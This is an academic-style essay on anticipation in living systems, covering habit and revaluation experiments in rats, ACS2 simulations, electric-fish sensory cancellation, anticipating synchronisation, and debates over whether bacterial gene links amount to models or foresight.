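Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it reflects both what an action leads to and how much the animal wants that outcome now, and habitual if it continues regardless of how much the animal wants the outcome. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less after he devalued the food, whereas rats that had made 500 did not. This suggested that control passes from prediction to habit with practice.

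A habit in this sense could be either a policy or a stored payoff, and the revaluation test can't distinguish the two. An animal that passes the test uses expectations about the outcome in some form, though a successor representation would be enough to pass.

The overtraining effect is less dependable than Adams's result suggests. According to Dolan and Dayan, habits develop most readily when the animal has a single action and a single outcome, and when rewards follow an interval schedule. Such a schedule rewards the first press after a certain time has passed, so pressing faster earns little extra. Rats that learn two actions for two foods tend to remain sensitive to devaluation, even after long training.

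Results in people are less consistent. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues in which people with little training stopped working for a food they no longer wanted, while people with extensive training kept working for it. Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) later reported five experiments in which longer training failed to produce habits in people. In 2022, four laboratories led by Eva Pool tested this again in a preregistered study and found no overall effect of the amount of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that training might matter in people with little emotional stress, but this needs a separate test.

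Habit is hard to establish partly because the evidence for it is the absence of a difference. Rats may press equally whether or not the outcome has been devalued because they have formed a habit, or because the devaluation was too weak or the test too noisy to detect its effect. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, an outer part of a structure deep in the brain, leaves rats sensitive to the outcome's value even after extended training, while damage to the dorsomedial striatum, nearer the middle, makes them insensitive early in training. A weak devaluation procedure would not explain these opposite effects. The evidence for two kinds of control is therefore stronger than the evidence that repetition alone moves an animal from one to the other.

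### Choosing between a value and a model

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain has two controllers and relies on whichever estimate is more certain at the time. One controller stores values learned from prediction errors. The other learns a transition model and searches through it. The model makes better use of limited experience, because one discovery about a pellet's worth changes the estimate for every action that leads to pellets. However, searching through many steps requires approximations, and their errors do not disappear with practice. Stored values are unreliable at first but become reliable after many trials.

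Some invented numbers show how control could change hands. Let n be the number of trials, and suppose that the uncertainty of each estimate is

stored value: 100 / n

model: 4 + 20 / n

After 10 trials, the uncertainty is 10 for the stored value and 6 for the model, so the animal uses the model. The two uncertainties are equal at 20 trials. After 50 trials, the uncertainty is 2 for the stored value and 4.4 for the model, so the animal uses the stored value. An animal that has to learn about two actions and two outcomes gets less experience of each in the same number of trials, so its stored values take longer to become reliable. This may be why rats with two actions often remain goal-directed.

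The proposal explains why an animal would need both kinds of control, and it links the switch between them to something researchers can vary. It does not specify when the switch occurs, so the failures in people might mean only that it takes 20,000 trials rather than the 20 in this example. Because the explanation is so flexible, inconsistent overtraining results give it little support. Dolan and Dayan think the two kinds of control probably operate at the same time and compete, which would also make a sudden switch unlikely.

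### How ACS2 reproduces the rat results

ACS2, the program that Butz and Hoffmann used to simulate the rat experiments, is a later version of ACS, which Wolfgang Stolzmann described in 1997. ACS was meant to simulate and evaluate Hoffmann's theory that animals first learn what their actions bring about and only later learn the conditions under which this holds. Evidence from people supports part of the theory. *Explorations of anticipatory behavioral control (ABC)* (Hoffmann, Berner and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which people pressed a key to push a ball into a goal on a screen. The ball took 232 milliseconds to reach the goal when the goals were in one arrangement and 1,160 milliseconds when they were in the other. People were quicker to press when the ball was going to move fast. The ball moved after the press, so its speed could affect when the press began only if people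 expected it.

Each rule in ACS2 has a condition, an action and a predicted effect, such as "if the lever is present, press, and a pellet will appear". It also has a quality q, which measures how well it predicts, and an estimate of the reward that follows. A correct prediction raises q by 0.05 × (1 − q), and a wrong one lowers it by 0.05 × q. ACS2 treats a rule as reliable once q is above 0.9 and deletes it when q falls below 0.1. A rule that starts at q = 0.5 needs 32 correct predictions in a row to become reliable.

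In the simulation of the 1985 experiment, ACS2 first had 204 trials in which it could use a lever or a chain and eat the food that appeared, for a reward of 1,000. It then had 100 trials with food but no lever or chain, in which eating one of the foods gave a reward of 0. In the final 50 trials, both the lever and the chain were present but had no effect. ACS2 failed this test when it chose actions in its normal way, by their stored rewards weighted by the quality of the rules, because the second phase changed the value of eating the food but not the value of pressing.

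Butz and Hoffmann then added two mechanisms to ACS2, separately and together. In "mental acting", ACS2 looks for a reliable rule whose predicted effect matches the condition of another rule. For example, "press, and a pellet will appear" leads to "if a pellet is present, eat". Eating now earns 0, so ACS2 lowers the stored value of pressing without actually pressing, using the same kind of offline simulation as Dyna. In "lookahead action selection", ACS2 predicts the result of each available action when it has to choose, and takes into account the value of the best action in the predicted situation. With either or both mechanisms, ACS2 preferred the action that had led to the food that kept its value. It also passed the version with noise and light, though mental acting had a weaker effect there.

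As in the rats, the preference faded during the test. It faded sooner with mental acting than with look-ahead, because actions that no longer worked pushed the quality of their rules below 0.9. Mental acting ignores such unreliable rules, while look-ahead went on using them. The rats' rate of fading can't show which mechanism they use, since the rate in ACS2 depends on its settings. Butz and Hoffmann conclude only that the rats must have some anticipatory mechanism.

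They make a stronger claim about other programs: a model is not enough unless the program also generalises during learning. A learner that lists whole situations separately would treat "lever alone" and "lever and chain together" as unrelated, and could not carry over what it had learned from one to the other. This criticism of such a list is fair, but it does not rule out a learner that begins with separate descriptions of the lever and the chain. The experiment therefore shows a need for some form of generalisation more than for the form in ACS2.

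A third simulation matched the behavior of rats only when it left out part of their experience. In an experiment by Rescorla from 1990, pressing and pulling led to different foods during light, with one of these pairings also holding during noise and the other during a tone. Neither action then worked during light. In later tests with noise and tone, the rats avoided the action whose pairing had stopped working. ACS2 did the same without mental acting or look-ahead, because it had formed a general rule for "no tone", which covered both light and noise, and failure during light lowered the value of the whole rule. But the rats had also spent time between trials with no signal. When Butz and Hoffmann included these intervals, "no tone" no longer picked out light and noise, and the effect disappeared. The rats therefore probably did not rely on such a rule.

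Rats' behaviour at the moment of choice offers some evidence about whether they plan at that moment or rely on earlier simulation. Rats at a junction in a maze often hesitate and look back and forth. Dolan and Dayan report that rats that do this more learn better, that the behaviour becomes rarer with practice, and that damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, abolishes it. Hippocampal cells that normally fire when the rat is in a particular place also become active at choice points, in a pattern consistent with the rat internally exploring the routes ahead. These recordings are better evidence of look-ahead than the hesitation, which could be mere indecision, but researchers would still have to show that the rat's choice depends on this activity.

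### Cancelling self-made sensations

Sensory anticipation calls for a different type of test because it need not affect any choice. An animal that moves or makes a noise produces sensations of its own, and these can hide the ones it needs to notice. Under the reafference principle, the nervous system uses a copy of the motor command to predict these sensations, and it can then subtract the prediction:

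remaining signal = incoming sensation − predicted sensation

Mormyrids, African freshwater fish that produce weak electric pulses, are one of the best-studied cases. They have receptors that detect faint electric fields, including those of prey, but a fish's own pulse also excites these receptors. The fish appear to predict the effect of their own pulse and subtract it. In a made-up example, the pulse contributes 8 units and a nearby worm contributes 1, so subtracting a correct prediction of 8 leaves the worm's signal.

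In 1981, Curtis Bell reported an experiment on fish whose electric organs he had silenced with a drug. The brain still issued the command for a pulse, but no pulse followed. Bell delivered an artificial electric stimulus with each command for several minutes, then turned it off. The command alone now produced a response in the fish's sensory neurons that was roughly the opposite of their response to the stimulus. This "negative image" had been cancelling the response to the stimulus, and became visible only when Bell took the stimulus away.

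An animal could avoid distraction more simply by damping its senses whenever it acts. A cricket's nervous system damps the response of its hearing neurons during each of its own chirps, even when the cricket makes the singing movements silently. This damping could be a fixed reaction to the command to sing, with no prediction of what the chirp will sound like. The form of the fish's response, however, depends on the stimulus that recently followed the command. It is still a prediction about one action that the fish is already carrying out, so it is not evidence that the fish compares possible actions by the sensations they would bring.

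### The tests compared

The table shows how an animal that relies on only one kind of anticipation should respond to each test. Real animals probably combine several kinds. The "state" column applies to an animal that looks ahead when it chooses.

| Test | Implicit: fixed reaction | Payoff: stored value | Sensory: predicted sensation | State: predicted state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration without reward, then food at the end of the maze | No benefit from a learned layout | Values spread back from the food over repeated runs | May notice changes in the maze, but this does not select a route | Takes the right turns soon after finding food |
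| Revaluation away from the lever, then a test without food | Presses equally for both foods | Presses equally for both foods | No prediction about pressing | Presses less for the devalued food |
| Free food that makes pressing unnecessary | Keeps pressing | Presses less as the value of other activities rises | No prediction about pressing | Presses less once it has learned that food comes anyway |
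| Omission of an expected reward | No error signal | Error signal when the reward was due | Mismatch if it predicted the taste or smell | Mismatch with the predicted state |
| Removal of a sensation that has regularly followed a motor command | The same damping whatever the sensation was | No prediction about the sensation | A negative image of the missing sensation | No cancellation unless it also predicts sensations |
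| Choice tested immediately after revaluation and again after a rest | No change either time | No change, unless offline simulation during the rest has updated the values | No prediction about the choice | Changes its choice both times |

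## Whether an evolved or trained correlation is already a model

Suppose a rat presses a lever for food, and the food later makes it ill somewhere else. If the rat then stops pressing the lever, it must be using some expectation of what pressing brings. A bacterium that turns down its genes for breathing oxygen when it warms up, as it does on entering the low-oxygen gut, needs only a link from heat to those genes. Some theorists hold that this link is already a model of the gut, and others that the bacterium anticipates without any model. Both sides accept the same experimental results, so they disagree mainly about what a model must be able to do.

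### The view that anticipation always needs a model

This view goes back to Rosen, who defined an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself or its surroundings. To illustrate what he meant by a model, Stepp and Turvey describe a baseball outfielder running to catch a ball. A fielder who modelled the ball's flight would encode its position and speed as numbers, apply the laws of mechanics, and decode the result as a place and a time, such as 5 metres away in 0.72 seconds. The calculation models the flight if its answer matches where and when the ball lands, and it helps the fielder only if it finishes before the ball lands.

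Tagkopoulos and colleagues call the circadian clock an internal model and suggest that a microbe's regulatory network may largely embody a probabilistic model of its habitat.

Later writers who follow Rosen have turned this into a general scheme, which fits the bacterium that meets lactose and then maltose. Lactose outside the cell puts the cell into an internal state, A, in which the lactose regulator is active. Maltose puts it into another internal state, B, in which it makes proteins for digesting maltose. A link inside the cell from A to B matches the order of the sugars in the gut. The step from A to B takes minutes and the maltose takes about three hours to arrive, so the cell is already in B by then. On this view, the two states and the link between them are the model. The link condenses many past pairs of events into one rule, and the organism need not be aware of it.

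Defenders of the view that such models occur throughout life argue that an organism that only reacted would always correct errors late, and some errors would kill it before the correction took effect. This is a good reason to expect anticipation to be common, but it is a reason to expect models only if anticipation requires them, which the defenders assume from the start.

### Four ways to acquire the link

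The same writers describe four ways an organism could acquire a link from A to B. One is mutation, which lets the cue's regulator switch on the gene responsible for B, as in the simplest account of adaptive prediction. If B's product also speeds up its own production, the cell can prepare quickly. This route requires a correlation that lasts for many generations, because selection could not act on one that held for half of one lifetime and never returned.

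Epigenetic inheritance passes on changes in gene activity, often through chemical marks on the DNA, without changing the DNA sequence. By this route, a first encounter with the cue marks a gene so that it keeps making a little of its product, even in the organism's offspring. When the cue returns, the product builds up and lowers the threshold at which a second gene responds to the outcome. Plants offer the best evidence. A plant that detects chemicals from neighbours being eaten by insects responds faster and more strongly if insects later attack it. In wild radish, the offspring of attacked plants have stronger defences and appear to inherit the relevant marks. However, the radish results concern attacks on the mother, not chemicals from her neighbours. Much of the preparation is also only readiness, because the plant begins full defence only when attacked.

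Associative learning links a cue to an outcome within one lifetime, as in Pavlov's dogs, by connecting the internal state the cue produces to the one the outcome produces.

In the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, individuals that learn an association sooner leave more offspring. Over many generations, selection favours mutations that make the association easier to learn, until descendants respond to the cue without learning. No known experiment shows a learned anticipatory link becoming inborn in this way. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki came close in 2002. They exposed fruit flies to orange and pineapple surfaces, one of which contained bitter quinine, then removed the quinine and let the flies choose where to lay eggs. They bred only from eggs laid on the surface that had not contained quinine. After 45 generations, the flies had become better at learning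 which flavour to avoid. An inborn dislike of orange would not have helped them, because the quinine switched flavours every generation. A version of the experiment that always paired quinine with orange could show whether the association itself becomes inborn.

### Canalisation

In Butz and colleagues' scheme, implicit anticipation requires only a policy, not a model. Riegler goes further and argues that anticipation in general comes from canalisation, in which a system's organisation confines it to certain paths. He takes the idea from the biologist Conrad Waddington, who pictured an embryo's development as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. After a small push up the side of a valley, the ball rolls back to the valley floor.

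His clearest case is the greylag goose, which uses its bill to roll a stray egg back to the nest. While the egg is there, the goose corrects for any sideways rolling. If someone takes the egg away halfway, the goose carries on until its bill reaches the edge of the nest. A bird that compared the feel of the egg with a prediction and acted on the difference should stop. Snakes show something similar. A python searches all around for its prey by smell even when it is holding the prey in its coils and so must have plenty of information from its own body about where the prey is. It then uses touch to find the head. Different senses guide successive stages, and the python usually succeeds in eating the prey.

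Riegler has described computer programs that work like this. Each rule has a set of conditions and a sequence of actions, but no predicted effect. The rules in ACS2, the program that simulated the rat experiments, do include one. Riegler's programs save computation by checking a sensation only when the current sequence calls for it.

Riegler's argument against internal models rests largely on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action matter without first examining all the ones that don't. This is a serious problem for a robot that tries to describe its whole surroundings in logical statements, but much less so for a rat with a few learned facts about levers and pellets, and it does not arise for a single link between two sugars. Riegler also cites people who keep solving water-measuring puzzles by a long method they have just learned when a shorter one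 would work. He suggests that people with an internal model would consult it and find the better method. But they may have a model and not use it, much as a practised animal may stop considering what its food is worth.

Canalisation explains the goose's behaviour well but the dog's poorly. According to Riegler, a dog whose hare disappears behind a bush uses the hare's last seen direction and speed to predict where it will come out, while a snake does not look where its prey ought to be by now. Calling both animals canalised leaves out this difference. The idea is also too broad by itself to identify anticipation, because a stone rolling down a real valley is canalised and anticipates nothing. The goose's routine is suited to getting the egg back because geese that rolled eggs back presumably lost fewer of them.

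### Strong anticipation

Daniel Dubois called anticipation "weak" when it relies on a model and "strong" when it comes from the system itself. Stepp and Turvey defend the strong kind, and the outfielder is one of their examples. A fielder can catch the ball without calculating where it will land by watching how fast its image rises. Let T be the time the ball spends in the air, v its horizontal speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. Ignoring air resistance, at time t after the hit,

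height = (g/2) × t × (T − t)

distance from the landing point = v × (T − t)

For someone standing at the landing point, the height divided by the distance is

g × t / (2v)

The time of landing cancels out. If g is 10 metres per second squared and v is 20 metres per second, the ratio rises by 0.25 every second. The rise speeds up if the fielder is standing too far forward and slows down if the fielder is too far back. A fielder who runs so as to keep the rise steady arrives where the ball comes down without working out where or when it will land.

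A fielder who runs so as to keep the ball's image steady seems to be following a policy with a well-chosen input. Stepp and Turvey also argue that this strategy is not a hidden model, because a model represents its object without the object representing the model, whereas a steady image and a correct path each imply the other. The argument is weak, since the height of the mercury in a thermometer and the temperature also imply each other, and people still use one to represent the other. Their case is stronger when it rests on the fielder having to store much less than a theory of flight.

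Their main example is mathematical. In anticipating synchronisation, one system follows the future of another. Let x be a system that runs by itself, and let y be a copy that receives a signal from x and also compares itself with x:

dx/dt = f(x)

dy/dt = f(y) + K × (x(t) − y(t − τ))

The function f gives the rate at which a system changes, K is the strength of the coupling, and τ is a delay. The bracket is the difference between the present state of x and the state of y a time τ earlier. Suppose y is ahead of x by τ, so y(t) = x(t + τ). Then y(t − τ) = x(t), and the bracket is zero. The equation for y reduces to dy/dt = f(y), which holds because x follows the same rule at time t + τ. So y(t) = x(t + τ) is a solution, although the equations contain only present and past states.

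To see how y gets ahead of x, suppose that x increases by 1 unit an hour, so f is always 1, and that τ is half an hour and K is 1. At hour 10, x is 10. If y was 9.8 half an hour earlier, the bracket is 0.2, so y rises at 1.2 units an hour and begins to close the gap. With no gap, y would have been 10 half an hour earlier and would be 10.5 now, the value x will reach half an hour later. The lead is stable in this case only if K × τ is less than about 1.57. If τ is 2 hours and K is 1, each correction arrives so late that the errors grow. Stepp and Turvey report that too long a delay also destroys synchronisation in more complicated systems.

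Physicists have observed anticipation of this general kind in a pair of lasers. The transmitting laser feeds its own light back to itself after a delay. The same light reaches the receiving laser with almost no delay, so the receiver responds to it before the transmitter does.

### Whether y contains a model of x

One objection is that y already contains f, the rule by which x changes. Someone building a simulator of x would start by copying f. On this view, the coupling keeps the simulator on course, and the anticipation still depends on a model.

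Stepp and Turvey reply that the coupling term produces the anticipation and is neither a model of x nor a model of y. They also show that the copy need not be exact. In simulations with the Rössler system, a chaotic set of three equations, they gave x and y different settings. Anticipation became less reliable but persisted over a wide range of delays and coupling strengths. With identical settings, the correlation between y and the later course of x passed 0.99 in the best region. With different settings, the highest level on their map was 0.8. They also replaced y with a simple oscillator, which is not chaotic on its own, and it still anticipated the Rössler system.

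The oscillator is the best evidence against the objection, but it is more like the Rössler system than it seems. When the Rössler system's third variable is small, its first two equations describe a nearly steady rotation at the same rate as the oscillator, so the oscillator has roughly the right rhythm before the coupling begins. It makes a large error when the Rössler system suddenly changes course, a behaviour the oscillator lacks. All these results suggest that y needs some dynamics resembling those of x, and that a closer resemblance gives better anticipation.

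Another simulation cut the coupling between x and y. For a while, y behaved much as if it were still connected, then drifted away. How long this took depended on how closely its settings matched those of x. Stepp and Turvey suggest that an organism's daily rhythm in constant conditions may be the same kind of temporary persistence, and point to a duckweed whose daily rhythm of carbon dioxide output gradually faded. The suggestion fits fading rhythms better than the cyanobacterial clock, whose proteins cycle even in a test tube. In either case, the rhythm that continues without the sun must come from something inside the organism.

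Strong anticipation gives good reason to doubt that anticipation needs a separate process to calculate a future and consult it, but weaker reason to doubt that an anticipating system must resemble what it anticipates. Stepp and Turvey describe strongly anticipating systems as purely reactive at some level, because each state depends on earlier ones, but acknowledge that the same could be said of systems with models.

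Schomaker (2004), in *Anticipation in cybernetic systems*, argues the opposite, that all anticipation needs some representation. He ranks controllers by what their actions depend on. The simplest uses only present input, and successive types add recent inputs, the system's own recent actions, expected inputs, and finally expected actions. He argues that past states can persist in a physical system through inertia, but that a system needs a dedicated place to compute and hold an expected state.

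His example is the jumping spider, which leaps at moving prey and has to set the force and direction of the leap before taking off. If the prey moves at 2 centimetres a second and the leap takes a tenth of a second (invented figures), the spider must aim 2 millimetres ahead. This shows that the spider uses the prey's motion as well as its position, but not that it stores a future position, because a fixed connection from the prey's speed to the leg muscles could produce the same leap. The spider would then need recent inputs but no expected ones. Jumping spiders also take detours that put the prey out of sight, which is harder to explain this way because the animal must keep going towards something it cannot see.

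### Three demands on a model

The two sides often seem to mean different things by "model". They use at least three criteria, and a system can meet one without meeting the others.

One requirement for a model is that the parts of the system correspond to events or states outside it, and the connections between the parts correspond to the relations between those events or states. Another is that the system can move to its next state even when the event that normally causes that state does not occur. The strictest is that the system can start from a state that is not present, or an action it has not tried, and predict what would follow.

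A gene network matches the structure of its environment only in a narrow way. In *E. coli*, the link runs from lactose to maltose and not back again, like the order in which the gut presents the two sugars. The cell also makes maltose proteins before any maltose arrives. But it needs real lactose to begin, and making the proteins early doesn't stand in for the arrival of maltose and prepare the cell for whatever comes next. The simulated organisms of Tagkopoulos and colleagues went slightly further, because their timer proteins kept breaking down after the signal ended and so measured the delay before food. None of these networks can start without a cue, and although an experimenter can supply one, the cell has no way to try it out for itself.

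A clock has a richer structure. Its stages correspond to times of day, in the right order and with roughly the right durations, and it keeps cycling in constant light without dawn as a cue. However, it can only run from its current state. At noon, a cyanobacterium can't run its clock forward to midnight, find out what it will need then, and return to noon. A light pulse can shift the clock, but this moves the whole cell to a different time rather than letting the cell consider that time.

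The clock is also a problem for Rosen's followers, who say that a model anticipates because its internal steps run faster than the events outside. A clock runs no faster than the day, and prepares for dawn by switching on the morning genes slightly before sunrise. So either speed is not essential to an anticipatory model, or the clock isn't one, although Tagkopoulos and colleagues present it as an obvious case of an internal model.

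A payoff table matches the world only in its rewards, and it cannot advance because its entries do not lead to other states. But an agent with such a table can look up the value of going left while it goes right, which neither the clock nor the gene network can do for any action. For an action the agent has never tried, the table holds only the designer's initial value. The payoff table therefore does not fit neatly between the clock and the transition model on a single scale of how much each resembles a model.

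A transition model can meet all three demands, though how well depends on what it has learned. An agent can use one to combine steps it has taken separately into a route it has never followed. But if the agent has never opened a particular door, a model that only lists past transitions has no entry for what lies behind it. To predict the result of a new action, the model needs a general rule, such as "doors in this building lead to corridors". Errors also accumulate with each predicted step. If each step has an independent 0.9 chance of being right, a ten-step prediction is entirely right only about 35% of the time.

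| System | Matching structure | Advances without matching input | Starts from absent states or untried actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene network | The order of cue and outcome | One step, after a real cue | No |
| Circadian clock | The order and length of the day's stages | Yes, for many cycles | No |
| Payoff table | Rewards only | No | Estimates rewards for actions not being taken, but not the states they lead to |
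| Transition model | States, actions and what follows them | Yes, with growing error | Yes for absent states; for new actions, only with a general rule |

By these tests, y in anticipating synchronisation resembles the clock. It has a matching structure and keeps running for a time after the connection breaks. While the connection lasts, the coupling pulls y back towards x's future state, so y cannot simulate what would happen from a different state.

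### Whether matching structure is enough

If matching structure is enough to make something a model, almost any reliable correlate of the world may qualify. *Self-organization, Memory and Learning* (Mungan, Clément and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments and simulations on a possible example, disordered solids such as glasses, whose particles have no regular arrangement. When researchers push such a material back and forth by a fixed amount, its particles rearrange until they follow a repeating path. The material then carries a trace of how far it was pushed. In a later test cycle, the particles end up closest to where they began when the test push is about as large as the training push. In one model, random pushes within a fixed range left a similar trace.

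Mungan and colleagues describe the result as an internal representation of the environment, because the changes inside the glass come to mirror the changes outside it. They see it as an elementary form of sensing that simple organisms might have used. The glass retains traces of past pushes, but few people would say it has a model that lets it anticipate the next one.

Defenders of the modelling view reply that a model requires more than a resemblance. It has to capture which event follows which and reach its second state before the corresponding outside event happens, and the organism has to use it to prepare in a way that helps it stay alive. The bacterium that meets lactose satisfies all these conditions, whereas the glass moves only when someone pushes it and has nothing to gain from being ready.

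The reply excludes the glass, but not every trivial device. Suppose a roof window has a switch that closes it when the air becomes very humid. Humid air often comes before rain, so the window closes before the rain starts and the carpet stays dry. The window meets every requirement in the scheme except being alive. That requirement excludes the window, but being alive does not change how the switch relates to the rain. Defenders could instead accept that simple models are everywhere, as some of them do for living things. The word "model" then explains little. Saying that the bacterium anticipates because it has a model would mean only that it has a useful link from cue to preparation.

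The scheme also leaves a choice to the person who applies it. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, a paper about consciousness, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue that describing a physical system as computing something depends on how an observer picks out its states, draws its boundaries and maps the states to meanings. A similar worry applies to the warming bacterium. Writers who follow Rosen have treated reduced activity of aerobic genes as the internal state for the cue, and increased activity of low-oxygen genes as the internal state for the outcome. But both changes prepare the cell for low oxygen, and the experiments found that both follow warming, not that one causes the other. Another observer could equally choose the cell's heat sensor as the first state and all the changes in respiration as the second. The cell's causal links limit the choice, since no relabelling will make maltose switch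 on the lactose genes, but they do not settle which state stands for what.

Tagkopoulos and colleagues make a more specific claim, which is easier to test, that the network embodies a probabilistic model. A probabilistic model of the gut should contain something that corresponds to the probability of the outcome given the cue. In the formula for the best amount of protein to make in advance, the probability p appears only multiplied by E, the largest possible benefit. With K and a at 1, a cell does best to make 2 units both when p is 0.9 and E is 10 and when p is 0.45 and E is 20. The probability can't be recovered from the amount the cell makes, because selection has fitted that amount to the product of likelihood and benefit. In this respect the link resembles a stored payoff more than a model of which events follow which.

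A cell that stored its prediction of maltose separately from the benefit of maltose could adjust as soon as it detected a change in that benefit, as a rat does when it no longer wants a food. Suppose an experimenter made maltose much less useful to *E. coli* by supplying plenty of another food when the maltose arrives, but kept maltose following lactose as reliably as before. A cell with an inherited link should keep preparing as much as ever on meeting lactose, even after several such cycles, until mutants that prepare less take over. If single cells instead prepared less after a few cycles, without genetic change, they would be doing more than passing on a fixed link. Even then, they might have learned only that preparing now brings less benefit. To show that they predicted maltose itself, an experimenter would have to change its usefulness without letting them meet the two sugars in sequence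 again.

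## Whether implicit anticipation counts as foresight

Researchers define foresight in different ways, and some definitions don't mention models. Deciding whether the link from heat to genes in *E. coli* is a model therefore would not settle whether the bacterium foresees the loss of oxygen.

### Rival definitions

The strictest definition of foresight comes from research on human memory. Suddendorf and Corballis (2007), in *The evolution of foresight*, tie foresight to mental time travel, their term for reliving past events in the mind and "pre-living" future ones. They distinguish mental time travel from two simpler ways of using the past to deal with the future. In procedural prospection, an animal responds to a present sign of what is coming, as Pavlov's dogs did. Semantic prospection draws on general knowledge, which a person can call up without any such sign. For example, a person who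 knows that the sun will set tonight is using semantic prospection, while a person who pictures the light fading over a particular beach is engaged in mental time travel.

Animals cannot describe what they imagine, so Suddendorf and Corballis set conditions on behaviour instead. The animal must act voluntarily to solve a problem it will meet only later, and the researcher must rule out chance, inborn tendencies and both simpler kinds of prospection. In a 2006 experiment, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to get grapes out of an apparatus with a tool. They then let the apes choose from two suitable tools and six useless ones an hour before the apes could use the apparatus again. On average, the apes took a suitable tool and brought it back on 7 of 16 trials, and one orangutan did so on 15. Suddendorf and Corballis object that the same tools were right every time,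 so the apes may have learned to hold on to them. The apes also presumably wanted grapes throughout, so the experiment does not test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which says that nonhuman animals cannot act for a need they don't have at the moment, such as thirst when they have just drunk.

A less demanding definition of foresight does not require imagining a vivid scene. Some theorists of anticipation hold that an organism has a true mind, rather than being a merely adaptive system, once it can represent the world without a current stimulus and use that representation to guide its behaviour towards a goal. The represented state may not exist yet, or may be something the organism only wants.

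The broadest definition of anticipation comes from biology. *The cognitive cell* (Lyon, 2015) gives several mental terms a broad biological sense and a narrow human sense. In the broad sense, anticipation is a change in behaviour based on an expectancy that if X is happening, then Y should happen. In the narrow sense, it is an expectation, based on past experience, that the agent could make explicit to itself, and it includes planning. Lyon is writing about anticipation, not foresight, so concluding that bacteria have foresight requires a further argument.

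### The case against

The argument that implicit anticipation is not foresight has two premises:

1. An individual has foresight only when its own representation of an absent future state guides it.
2. In implicit anticipation, only a present cue and a fixed link guide the individual.

The first premise should require that an agent with foresight can represent a state it does not currently perceive, and can also think of that state on other occasions. Requiring that no present stimulus prompted the representation would wrongly deny foresight to a woman who packs an umbrella because she heard a forecast.

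Lyon objects to definitions that measure every organism against humans, and offers respiration as a contrast. Research on respiration doubtless began with concern for human breathing, but biologists followed the evidence to a chemical process, the oxidation of a molecule called NADH, that very different organisms share. Defenders of the first premise can use the same comparison. Biologists extended the word "respiration" to bacteria because they found the same process there, and nobody has found in bacteria the process people use to think about tomorrow's rain. Lyon also points to similar chemistry in the memories of bacteria and animals, but this is better evidence for a shared way of storing the past than for a shared way of representing the future.

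Westerhoff, Brooks and colleagues (2014), in *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms*, also object to human-centred definitions. They propose that all forms of life show some or all features of intelligence, including anticipation, if we leave words such as "human" and "brain" out of its definition. This is probably true, but it leaves open whether the definition needs those words.

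Suddendorf and Corballis would think the first premise too lenient, since a person can represent a future state without picturing herself in it. But their stricter standard seems to exclude too much. They mention K.C., a patient with amnesia who knew facts and how to play chess but could not recall a single event from his own life. If such a patient avoids a move because he works out that it will lose his queen two turns later, he is using a prediction about the future to choose. They could call this semantic prospection, but it seems odd to deny that it is foresight.

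One objection to the second premise is that the fixed link may represent the future. Chrisley's *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems* considers theories on which a state's content depends on its evolutionary history. Suppose that a nervous state occurred in an animal's ancestors ten seconds before a predator arrived, and that this timing helps to explain why later generations inherited the state. On such a theory, the state represents the predator's future arrival. By the same reasoning, the warmed bacterium's state would represent a future loss of oxygen, because selection preserved the state for the oxygen loss that usually followed it.

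Chrisley also raises a difficulty for this view. We could read the animal's state as "the predator will be here in ten seconds" or as "the predator is now ten seconds away". Likewise, the bacterium's state might represent that oxygen will be low or that the bacterium is now inside an animal. Chrisley suspects the choice may not matter. It does matter if foresight requires a representation of the future, because whether the bacterium has foresight would then depend on which reading we choose, with no difference in the cell.

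Defenders of the second premise can avoid this by setting a stricter standard for representation. According to *Predictive coding and representationalism* (2016), representations guide action, share the structure of what they stand for, can operate apart from it, and let the system detect errors. The bacterium's link guides the cell and matches the order of two events. But it does nothing until heat arrives, and when oxygen stays plentiful, no error signal changes the link. By this standard, the cell has no representation of the future.

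Clocks are a harder case for the second premise. If Scialdone and colleagues' first model of thale cress is right, the amount of the molecule T tracks the time until dawn, keeps changing in the dark, and guides how fast the leaf uses its starch. A critic could say that T only marks the present stage of the plant's cycle, and Chrisley describes this choice between readings. Even so, the plant is not merely responding to a present cue. The second premise is sound for the bacterium but doubtful for the plant, at least until someone finds out whether T exists.

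### The case for

People who count implicit anticipation as foresight argue that foresight is supposed to explain why behaviour regularly suits events that haven't happened yet. This would be an extraordinary coincidence if no information about those events had shaped the behaviour. On this view, foresight is whatever supplies that information and puts it to use, so an inherited link between a cue and a response is a simple kind of foresight.

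Lyon describes an experiment that shows how much such information can matter, using three species of *Burkholderia*, a group of bacteria that includes a rice pathogen and a human one. As these bacteria become crowded, chemical signals between them build up and trigger the production of oxalate. When growth later stops, the cells release ammonia, which makes their surroundings toxically alkaline unless oxalate counteracts it. Mutants without the signalling produced ammonia at about the same rate as normal cells, but their populations crashed soon after growth stopped. The normal cells began making oxalate while their surroundings were still neutral, so the toxicity did not trigger it.

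Relying on information about past crowding does not rule out foresight, because people show foresight when they rely on a weather forecast, which is also based on past observations.

The complaint that the broad definition covers too much is harder to answer. Suddendorf and Corballis ask whether storing food is fundamentally different from storing body fat for the same shortage, and answer "Perhaps not." Supporters of the broad definition can exclude a tortoise's shell, because the tortoise has it whether or not there is any sign of danger. But an animal that puts on fat when the days shorten is responding to a sign of the coming shortage, so they must accept that getting fat in autumn can be foresight.

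A more basic objection is that foresight explains more than why a behaviour suits a later event. Because she expects rain, the woman may pack an umbrella, bring in the washing and move a picnic indoors. If she learns that the forecast was for another town, she may drop all three plans. The bacterium's link produces the same changes in gene activity every time and cannot help the cell with any other problem. Supporters of the broad definition can accept this difference and say that the woman has a more flexible kind of foresight.

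Foresight and preparation can also occur separately. In *Foresight has to pay off in the present moment*, a commentary on Suddendorf and Corballis's paper, Ainslie (2007) argues that foresight takes more than scenarios built from memories. If a smoker vividly pictures lung disease and then lights another cigarette, we would ordinarily say that he foresees the disease but does nothing about it. Since foreseeing does not guarantee preparation, preparation alone may not be good evidence of foreseeing.

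### Dennett's four kinds of creature

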